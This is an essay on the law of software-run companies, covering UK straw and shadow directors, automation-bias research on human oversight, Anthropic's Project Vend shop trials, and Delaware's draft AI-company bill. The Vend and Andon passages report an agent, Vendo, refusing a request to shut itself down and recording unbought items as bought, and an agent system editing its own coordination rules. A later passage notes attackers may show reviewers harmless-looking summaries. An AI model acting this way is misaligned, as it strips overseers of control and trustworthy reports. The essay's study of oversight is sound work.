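Quayside is the obvious candidate for shadow director, since it is a legal person and Tom follows its instructions, but it would probably benefit from an exception that exists for ordinary corporate groups. Under the act, a parent company does not become a shadow director of its subsidiary, for the purposes of the general duties, merely because the subsidiary's directors usually do as it says.

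The parent LLC would have less protection if the bakery became insolvent. A court can order a shadow director to contribute to a failed company's debts for letting it keep trading when insolvency was plainly unavoidable, and parent companies are not exempt from this rule. The liquidator would still have to collect from the LLC, a foreign company that may own nothing except the bakery's shares.

The person who launched the program is a better target if they still adjust its goals or approve its plans. A liquidator could argue that the instructions are theirs and that they used the program as they might use a secretary. The argument is much weaker if the person gave up control years ago and doesn't know what the program is telling Tom. Someone who wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to launch a program they can't control afterwards.

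The developer is even less involved in running the company. A firm that sells the same program to thousands of bakeries hasn't instructed any particular board, and each bakery's directors chose to buy the program. The firm might be liable for selling a defective product, but that would not make it responsible for running the bakery.

The humans who speak for Mill One and Mill Two, the bakery's corporate directors, might also escape liability. Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall* (2006) summarises a case about a man who had absolute control of a corporate director. Neither he nor the corporate director had done any of the work. The court decided that the corporate director owed duties to the company on whose board it sat, but that the man did not.

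A person can also become a director in law by acting as one. New Law Journal's *Company law* (2009) reports a Court of Appeal decision that this depends on what a person has done, not what he is called. The case concerned a Mr Holland, who made decisions for a company that was the sole director of many others. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled by three to two that he was not a director of those other companies, because he had acted only as a director of their corporate director.

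One existing rule punishes straw directors for following instructions. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, someone who helps to manage a company and knowingly acts on the instructions of a banned person can become personally liable for its debts. The Companies Act 2006 also preserves any liability of a banned person who continues to act as a shadow director. These rules would apply to Tom if the bakery's owner were a disqualified fraudster and he knew it. They don't cover Quayside's program, because a court can't disqualify software from managing companies.

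### Would a careful person refuse the job?

The best defence of the human-director requirement is that these penalties give directors a reason to demand real control, which section 155 doesn't require. Someone who could lose her savings and career might insist on seeing the accounts, limiting the payments the software can make and having a practical way to stop it, and she might turn down the post if the owner refused. A company that wanted a reputable director would then have to give her that control.

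Sark offers some evidence that banning one director can deter others. Most of the island's adults were thought to be involved in the trade, but after the Manchester ruling one director told Piggott that fewer than 100 were still directors. However, ICIJ later found that the trade had survived by moving to other countries. Crowshaw may have kept more than 2,000 directorships in Dublin and the Isle of Man.

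The chance of a ban also seems low. In August 2013, LexisNexis reported that investigations by the Insolvency Service led to about 100 disqualifications a month, with an average length of around six years. The UK had about 3.2 million companies at the time, so that was roughly one ban a year for every 2,600 companies. Most bans involved failed companies, so the risk was higher for their directors and lower for everyone else. Tom therefore has little to fear if the software pays the bakery's bills on time. The penalties mainly discourage people from fronting for software that fails, rather than from giving up control.

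Directors caught being passive often receive short bans. LexisNexis (2013) also describes *Reza*, in which a wife neglected her duties as a director for 18 years. Apart from the James family's case, the two most recent cases below come from a scheme that helped owners of failing companies avoid paying their debts. The government notice *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* and Credit Connect's *Four-year ban for director at companies linked to fraudulent scheme* (2026) describe these cases.

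| Director | Conduct | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Neville Taylor, 2025 | Took payment to replace the directors of 12 companies and made little or no attempt to check their affairs | 9 years |
| Helen and Christopher James, 2026 | Ran a business that sold equipment belonging to its lenders | 8 years each, proposed |
| Nigel James, 2026 | Signed 13 finance agreements and left the stock to others | 4 years, proposed |
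| Suzanne Harley-Davies, 2026 | Failed to exercise control of two companies | 4 years |
| The wife in *Reza*, 2013 | Left all her duties undone for 18 years | 2 years |

The law allows bans of 2 to 15 years, so the wife in *Reza* received the minimum. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that courts reserve long bans for people who take an active part in the harm or take on many directorships for money. A passive director of a single company can expect a shorter ban.

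A ban of any length would hardly trouble Tom, who is retired and doesn't want to run a company. It would trouble Ana much more, because her job requires her to sit on boards. Directors abroad may be able to ignore even harsher penalties, such as prison. In *Businessman who remains in Spain despite prison sentence banned as company director*, the government announced a seven-and-a-half-year ban for Jack Mason, who was living in Barcelona instead of serving a prison sentence for contempt of court.

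How much a financial penalty deters a director depends on what he owns. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 2% chance that the bakery will fail and a court will order him to repay its £400,000 loan. The expected cost to someone who could pay is £8,000, far more than the £100 fee for taking the job. But if Tom has only £3,000 in savings, his expected cost is £60, so on average he gains by accepting. Raising the penalty to £4 million wouldn't change his calculation.

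Liability may therefore push careful people with savings out of the role and leave it to people with little to lose. That suits Quayside, but it is a serious problem for the deterrence argument, which assumes that an owner who can't find a willing director will have to offer better terms.

Insurance can weaken the threat of liability for richer directors too. A UK company can buy a policy that covers its directors for negligence, so the bakery could buy one for its director. Such policies normally exclude dishonesty, and an insured director can still be banned. An insurer might also ask who really makes the bakery's decisions before offering cover, which could bring some of the scrutiny that the threat of liability was supposed to produce.

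Quayside could also promise to repay anything Tom loses. The Companies Act prevents the bakery from indemnifying him against its own claims, but the restriction covers only promises by UK companies, so a promise from a foreign LLC appears to fall outside it. Tom would then depend on Quayside to pay after its business had failed.

The deterrence argument works best when an outsider cares who the director is. Banks often require the directors of a small company to guarantee its loans personally. Ana would want to understand the £400,000 loan before she risked her house, and if she refused to sign, the bakery might not get the money. Tom would probably sign, but his guarantee would be worth at most £3,000, and a bank that checked his finances would have good reason to refuse the loan.

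## Can one person supervise a business that software runs?

An honest director can check every decision only if the business is small. In a larger one, she can check some decisions, set limits on what the software may do, and keep the ability to stop it. How much control this gives her depends on how well she knows the business and on who chooses which decisions she sees.

Suppose the bakery has grown into a chain of forty shops, and its new owner wants Ana, now the only director, to do the job properly. A program sets prices, orders ingredients, arranges shifts and answers customers, making about fifty decisions a day for each shop.

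### Four kinds of control

Ana could approve each decision before the program carries it out, or let it act and check a sample afterwards. She could set limits in advance, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved suppliers. She could also keep a way to stop the program, for instance by arranging for the bank to freeze its access to the account.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop", one who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions as "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall results as "over the loop". Ana would probably combine these arrangements, approving loans herself and letting the program set the price of buns.

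At a minimum, the law may expect a director to limit what the program can do and have a way to stop it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a responsible director could not authorise an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions, so a director can't easily claim that harm caused this way was unforeseeable. The paper also promotes a technical system for imposing these limits, but its legal argument doesn't depend on that system.

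### How long would full review take?

Forty shops with fifty decisions each make 2,000 decisions a day. If Ana needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours. If she did nothing else in an eight-hour day, she could review 240 of them, or 12%. The bakery would need nine full-time reviewers to check every decision.

| What Ana reviews | Decisions a day | Time at two minutes each |
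|---|---|---|
| Everything in forty shops | 2,000 | About 67 hours |
| As many as fit into a working day | 240 | 8 hours |
| Everything in one shop | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| The 2% that the program refers to her | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |

Two minutes is probably more than a person needs to review the price of a bun, but it is far too little for a £400,000 loan. Fifty decisions a day per shop seems realistic. The AI agent that runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it makes "dozens of decisions daily". One person could review all of those and still have most of the day left, but she couldn't do the same for forty shops, or for forty small companies that had each appointed her as their required human director.

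If Ana checks 240 decisions at random, she will learn a lot about common mistakes. If 1% of the program's decisions are bad, or 20 a day, she has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one on any given day. But if only one decision that day is bad, her chance of seeing it is 12%. A random sample is therefore a poor defence against a rare disaster, because she will probably miss it, and if she does find it, the money will already be lost.

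### Who decides what the director sees?

Ana could instead set the program to refer only large or unusual decisions to her. If it refers 2% of all decisions, she has 40 a day to review and can spend up to 12 minutes on each.

Large decisions are fairly easy to define. Ana might require her approval for any payment above £5,000. The program could still spend £50 on each of the other 1,960 decisions, or £98,000 a day, without her approval, so she would also need to cap the daily total.

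Unusual decisions are harder to define, and in practice the program might decide which ones count. Andon Market's agent reported that in one week, without human approval, it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work, and changes to employees' schedules. When a checkout tool broke, it told "the Board" immediately. The agent seems to have referred problems it couldn't solve by itself, which are not necessarily the decisions a human would want to stop. This is the agent's own account, so it may be incomplete.

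A program might even change the rules on who handles what. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of agents whose human owner approves the most important decisions. Two of the agents got stuck passing a website update back and forth, so the system changed its own rules to have a coordinating agent settle such disputes. The change was sensible, and nothing suggests that it affected what the owner sees. But Ana wouldn't want the program to be able to edit the rule about consulting her.

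In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper also argues that referring every action to a human can be less safe than referring fewer, because each request uses up attention and makes the next approval more automatic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness. It also mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attackers deliberately causing the fatigue, or showing reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

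### How well do people check software?

People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to Ana's position. In one group, 34 people approved or rejected an agent's actions one at a time. They approved 96 (40.3%) of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

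Other participants wrote rules in advance. In the initial sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that Ana can write a good set of limits on her first day and leave the program to run within them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If Ana can approve an order with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, she will probably approve more bad orders.

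An initial study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate.

These results may not apply to company directors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and that research on what people do in real workplaces is only beginning. A volunteer in an experiment also has much less to lose than a director.

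### Blame without control

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants, with or without a computer's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that people who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, though less accurately than the algorithm alone. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no gain in accuracy. Both report that the score affected black and white defendants differently.

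Green later argued more broadly that rules for governments' use of algorithms often require human oversight, but that people mostly can't provide the correction these rules require. The rules still reassure the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. Green therefore wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. Something similar could happen with the bakery if a bank lent to it more readily because Ana was a director, without asking how many of the program's decisions she sees.

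Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

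Ana could end up in this position because she owes the bakery a duty of care and a court can't disqualify the program. But a director has more choice than a typical machine operator. She can refuse to install the program or insist on tighter limits, and if she accepts an arrangement she knows she can't supervise, she deserves some of the blame. Elish's argument applies better to a director who joins after the program is running and whom the owner will replace if she asks for changes.

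### When does checking work?

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four studies without it used experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine that found bias recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Any bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their real jobs.

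*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers similar evidence. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the American public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, while a director also has to notice things that the software doesn't report.

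The best reason to have a human supervisor is that she may know something the software doesn't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to help students. About two-thirds of their interventions plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* cites a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in the extra information they had. Ana may likewise know that a supplier is about to close, but she has no such advantage if everything she knows about the bakery comes from the program's reports.

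The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's data on agents in use, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned where trouble usually starts, or they may give agents harder work, which causes more trouble.

### What would a director have had to catch?

The best-documented trial of an AI agent in business began in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees and enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic reported that the first version lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools and largely eliminated loss-making weeks.

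The table lists some of the mistakes from both phases, with a control that might have stopped each one.

| What the agents did | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | A ban on selling below cost |
| Told customers to pay into an account that Claudius had made up | A fixed list of payment accounts |
| Prepared a contract on the future price of onions, which US law bans | A reviewer who knew or checked the law |
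| Offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | A ban on hiring without approval |
| Announced that an employee had become chief executive | Keeping appointments out of the agent's hands |
| Granted refunds and store credits too freely | A regular look at the totals |

Most of these mistakes would have been easy to prevent if somebody had thought of the right rule beforehand. The onion contract is more worrying. It covered 400 pounds of onions at a baseline price of $260, which is below any sensible spending limit for referring contracts to a director, and Ana could have spent her two minutes on it and seen nothing wrong. It fell through because an employee happened to know about the Onion Futures Act of 1958.

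Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering requests for new products worked better. Claudius also couldn't pay for purchases itself, so it always had to go to a human first.

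This caution was justified. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Agents have improved since then. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson says he doesn't "think humans can do much better" at running the vending business. He has an interest in saying so, but he was also frank about failures elsewhere. Before a *Fortune* conference, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tested Vendo, an agent meant to buy supplies for attendees. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, so a director who relied on its records would have found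 nothing wrong.

Someone also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. That person may have had no authority to ask, and Andon could presumably have switched Vendo off. Still, the refusal shows why Ana should be able to stop the program without its cooperation. Calling the bank would be more reliable than messaging the agent.

The bigger shops revealed a problem that no approval system would catch. At Andon Market, a worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop's agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months the agent only gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess the worker again. Humans then reviewed the recommendation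 and carried it out. Until Andon stepped in, there was no dismissal for a director to approve or reject. Ana would have had to look at the attendance records herself and ask why the agent was still only giving warnings.

Employees may be better placed than a director to notice such mistakes. Andon's café in Stockholm has no stove, but its agent ordered 120 eggs in the first week. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, also mentions that the agent ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A director reading invoices in an office might think both orders normal for a café, so it would help if the baristas could telephone her.

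### How boards use AI

Most boards are far from handing their businesses over to software. In Birchall (2026), *Bots in the boardroom*, a manager whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year says that AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. But one director asks an AI to argue against every acquisition, and some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board.

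A few boards have given an AI a seat and a vote, which a recruiter of directors calls "very uncommon". Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in 2025, and SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot project.

Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors and senior executives. Of the directors, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep making. The firm may have attracted respondents already interested in AI, and a board reviewing the question hasn't necessarily settled it.

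Using AI to read board papers could help Ana by giving her more time for the decisions that need it. It would help much less if the bakery's own program wrote the papers and the same model summarised them for her. Like Seymour Cash, the summary might miss whatever the program had missed. Ana would do better to spend some of the time she saves visiting the shops.

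## Should the law drop the human director and regulate the software-run company instead?

A draft Delaware bill from June 2026 would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), for a single member. An AIC would have no board, and its required human contact would have no duty to supervise the software. The bill relies instead on capital, records and the ability to switch the agent off, none of which a straw director provides. But lawmakers don't need to drop the human director to get these safeguards, because they could also require them of companies with human directors.

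Delaware News, the state's news service, announced in 2025 that a state commission on AI would write the bill by January 2026, but the commission finished about five months late. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects that to happen in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax.

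### An AI agent as manager

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the AIC in Chapter 81. Chapter 80 would set up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can relax some of its rules, and AICs would exist only as part of that trial.

The bill defines an AI agent as software that makes decisions and acts on set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member chooses the agent, which runs the business and can act on the company's behalf. If the company loses its agent, the member has 30 days to choose another and must run the business in the meantime.

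The member keeps the power to read every record, change the agent's training, take out profits and close the company. An AIC without a member must close, and its operating agreement can't change that, so Bayern's plan for a company with no members wouldn't work here. One AIC also can't be the member of another.

The bill requires the agent to follow the operating agreement and the company to publish a statement of purpose and stay within it, but it doesn't require anyone to code limits into the agent. Suppose Harbour Foods, now a Delaware corporation, sets up an AIC to run a bakery, and the agent starts trading onion futures. The state could ask a court to dissolve the company, and Harbour Foods might be liable if it should have known, but nothing in the bill would have blocked the trade. The committee that runs the trial can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require a spending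 cap for a particular company.

The agent must also document every action in a signed record. A forty-shop chain making 2,000 decisions a day would produce about 1.5 million records in two years. The state can inspect them, and the member must keep them for two years after its part in the trial ends. The records would help anyone reconstructing a failure, but the bill doesn't require anyone to read them beforehand.

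### Does the bill require a human?

Press reports differ on whether Delaware's proposal would require a human. According to the headline of Cawley (2026), *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, a business would need "only a single human". PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes a single "human or organizational member". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes an entity "with no human in charge", which is closest to the proposal's text.

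A human could not apply to be the member of an AIC during the trial, though chapter 81 read alone seems to allow it. That chapter lets a member be an individual or one of several kinds of Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC. But chapter 81 is subject to chapter 80, where section 8005 lets only an "entity" apply to join the trial, and the definition of that word excludes individuals. If Delaware later made AICs permanent and dropped chapter 80, individuals could become members.

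The Delaware General Assembly's draft gives humans two smaller roles. The applicant must name an individual as the "point of contact", who deals with the committee and the Secretary of State. The application lists this person's contact details and any criminal convictions. The member must also have a "member representative", an individual who can act for it. The representative receives legal papers sent to the company and, by accepting the post, agrees that Delaware's courts have jurisdiction over him.

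One person could apparently fill both roles. That person would not have to read the agent's records, approve its decisions or know how to switch it off, and holding the roles would not by itself create a duty of care to the company. The bill therefore requires a human mainly as a point of contact. Tom could do the job honestly and well, with less legal risk than he faces as a British director.

The member itself might have no human in charge either. Quayside, the LLC bound to follow a program, could qualify if it were a Delaware LLC with enough money, because the bill doesn't require an applicant to name its owners. The committee might still turn it down, because it must decide whether the applicant has an "adequate understanding" of what it wants to test and a sufficient plan to monitor it. The committee can also ask for more information. Its members would probably want to question somebody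 who knew how the software worked, but the bill doesn't require that person to stay after the approval.

### Who pays for the agent's mistakes?

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", meaning that it can pay its debts as they fall due and has enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or securities it can sell quickly. If the minimum were $50,000 and the bakery owed $400,000, the bakery would need more than $450,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or such securities. A British private company, by contrast, can start with a single £1 share.

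In return, the member gets a liability shield. If the AIC had enough capital when it caused the harm, nobody could make Harbour Foods pay simply by arguing that the AIC was its instrument or agent. Harbour Foods loses the shield if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or let the AIC do business that Harbour Foods knew or should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. The definition of "willful" is unusually broad, since it covers someone who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

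TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the shield too generous and poorly justified. By contrast, Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, another law professor, questions whether an AIC would protect its owners at all.

The text gives some support to both. Suppose the bakery has $460,000 in assets when it sells contaminated bread to several cafés, which win $1 million in damages. It then owes $1.4 million and needs more than $1.45 million to be adequately capitalised, so it is about $990,000 short. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce this duty. Read literally, this makes Harbour Foods pay nearly all the damages, so limited liability protects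 it very little. But under another section, being the member does not by itself make Harbour Foods liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which section prevails.

Even if the creditors won that argument, they might collect nothing. The member is itself a company or similar entity, so its own owners ordinarily have limited liability too. An applicant must prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but the bill sets no such test for the member afterwards. Harbour Foods presumably has assets worth pursuing, but Quayside could pass its money on to somebody else and leave the cafés with a claim against an LLC with no assets.

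The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and a court might decide that care includes monitoring the agent. It is hard to see who would enforce this while the company is in business. Only the member can sue in an AIC's name, so Harbour Foods would have to sue itself. The operating agreement could apparently also waive liability for ordinary carelessness, since the bill forbids waivers only for worse conduct.

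Claims such as fraud usually depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove when the actor is a program. One clause of the bill therefore presumes that the agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. An AIC couldn't escape a fraud claim just because no human had intended to deceive anyone.

Contracts may cause more trouble. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, objects that a court can't tell from the member's duties whether a particular contract signed by the agent binds the company. The bill partly addresses this by making the manager the company's legal agent, so the ordinary law on agents' authority would apply. But it also presumes that outsiders know what is in the company's public filings. A flour supplier that never looked up the bakery's statement of purpose might have difficulty enforcing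 a contract outside it.

### Thirty months under supervision

The trial would last 30 months, and each company could test its idea for up to 24 months. An AIC that registered more than six months after the start would have less than 24 months before the trial ended.

A committee with ten voting members would decide who could take part. The voting members would include the Secretary of State, who would chair it, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or their designees. Applicants could ask for exemptions from state laws and licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. When Spotlight Delaware asked which rules companies might want to avoid, Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that proposed the bill, couldn't predict them.

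Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, the liability shield, when the trial ends, how to complain and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. The list doesn't explicitly require it to disclose that software manages the company. The company's name would have to contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC", but a flour supplier might not know what the initials stand for.

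The bill may also exclude ordinary shops. A company can test its idea only with a "counterparty", which the bill defines as an entity and therefore not an individual. The bakery could then sell bread to cafés but not to individual customers. The bill refers elsewhere to consumer protection, which suggests that the drafters may not have intended this.

The provisions on stopping the agent are the bill's clearest advantage over a human-director requirement. An applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent when the trial ends, or sooner if the state withdraws its approval. It must also describe emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. The Secretary of State can suspend a company's participation immediately and order the company to close if she has reasonable grounds to think the member is breaking the law or harming the state's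 residents.

The member still has to operate the switch. The bill doesn't require anyone to show that the switch works or to keep a human on call to use it. If Quayside were the member, its program would have to shut down the bakery's program, and the state's order would end the company's legal authority but might not stop the payments.

The public would see little of this, since the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last trial, but the act expires three years after it becomes law. If the state took the full six months allowed to start the trial, the act could expire before the report was due.

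### The dispute over Delaware's plan

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the main public case for the bill. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and compliance work. They argue that software will do business whether or not the law provides for it, and that a ban would push it offshore or onto anonymous networks. They say that giving it a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They also point out that people objected to earlier inventions such as the modern corporation before adopting them widely.

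Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc* supports part of this argument. It argues that existing law can't fill the accountability gap that AI agents create. Somebody must be able to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish who had authority, and in risky cases money must be available. The Delaware bill has provisions on all four, though the one on money may not work as intended.

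However, an ordinary LLC that runs its bakery with the same software is already a legal person that customers can sue. The AIC adds the capital, the records and the supervision, which companies would accept in exchange for a stronger shield. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the reason to take part. Callahan argued instead that the future is already here because Morgan Stanley lets AI agents use its trading platforms. But Morgan Stanley is a bank with human directors, and it can be sued over its agents' trades without becoming an AIC.

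The trial is also voluntary. An owner who wants to hide can keep using an ordinary LLC, so most applicants will be companies willing to be watched. Delaware might therefore learn very little about people like the bakery's secretive owner, even if it learns a lot about how well the participating companies perform.

Under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez therefore somewhat overstate the agent's powers when they describe an AIC that can sue "at the agent's direction". Zeberkiewicz likewise mentioned agents filing lawsuits.

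Both of them also have an interest in the plan. They write that a partnership "led by Norm Ai" is developing the framework for industry's involvement, and Norm Ai presents the same article on its website as an announcement of its partnership with the state. Norm Ai sells compliance software and could reasonably hope to sell some to AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. She has also told the state's AI commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so at least 20,000 of them would be needed to increase that revenue by 1%.

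On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the plan. According to TechSpot, he wanted details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of an Ars Technica report, adds that Comer thinks AICs would help owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their software. He also fears that opaque interests are using state AI projects to capture regulators and keep out competitors. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

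Comer's concern about responsibility is fair, but it also applies to ordinary companies, since limited liability always protects owners from paying for some of the harm their businesses cause. The harder question for Delaware is why the owner of an AIC should get extra protection against the argument that the company was merely the owner's instrument. Jenkins, a corporate lawyer, asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Put less dramatically, his objection is that whoever chooses the agent, can retrain it and takes the profits is usually best placed to prevent the damage.

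Insurers might supply some of the missing pressure. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as a new challenge for companies that insure directors. An AIC would have no directors to insure, but the bill lets it buy cover for its member, and an insurer would have good reason to ask who was supervising the agent.

Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*, with no human shareholder, owner or director required. His proposal goes further than Delaware's trial, which requires a member that has shown it has money.

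### Companies that humans own and AIs run

Yonathan Arbel and his co-authors propose a different kind of company in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They start from the problem of working out which AI did what. In their example, someone in 2030 asks an app to speed up her internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a group of cheaper agents examines the router. If an agent damages a neighbour's network, it is hard to tell which one to blame, or even how many there were.

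The article says the law must be able both to connect an AI's actions to a human and to treat a group of AIs as one lasting unit with consistent goals. To meet both needs, it proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Arbel and his co-authors expect the AIs to organise themselves into coherent units that "respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability".

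If an A-corp caused harm, the victim could sue it and collect from its property. The human owner would be identifiable, but he might not have to pay as well, depending on how much limited liability the law gave him. A court could stop an A-corp from trading by taking its property. The owner would be the obvious person to switch off its agents, if the law or the company's rules gave him the means.

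The prediction about incentives is the weakest part of the proposal. A fine deters an AI only if the AI is trying to keep the company's money and expects to be caught. Criminal software of the kind LoPucki worried about might accept the loss of one company and keep operating.

Requiring a human owner would exclude Quayside, which Delaware's bill might not do. But an owner can also be a figurehead. Tom could hold the A-corp's shares for someone else and sign an undated transfer of them. Unlike a straw director, he could replace the management, but only if he knew he had this power.

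### AI systems on the board

Other scholars would keep the board and let AI systems sit on it. If an AI director of the kind Daeenabi proposes votes for a ruinous loan, somebody else has to pay, and a law permitting AI directors would need to specify who. It could be the corporation, an insurer or the human directors who agreed to the loan. The shareholders could still remove the AI, but human directors could outvote it only if they were in the majority. Otherwise they would be in the same position as Ana when two corporate directors outvoted her.

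Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) gives AI a narrower role, as an independent director working alongside humans. Independent directors are outsiders who check on the managers, and they often have too little time to read everything. Software could read it all, and fear of offending the chief executive wouldn't influence it. Its independence would depend on who supplied and configured it. The human directors would still answer for the board's decisions, and they could stop the system if they controlled its access to the company's accounts.

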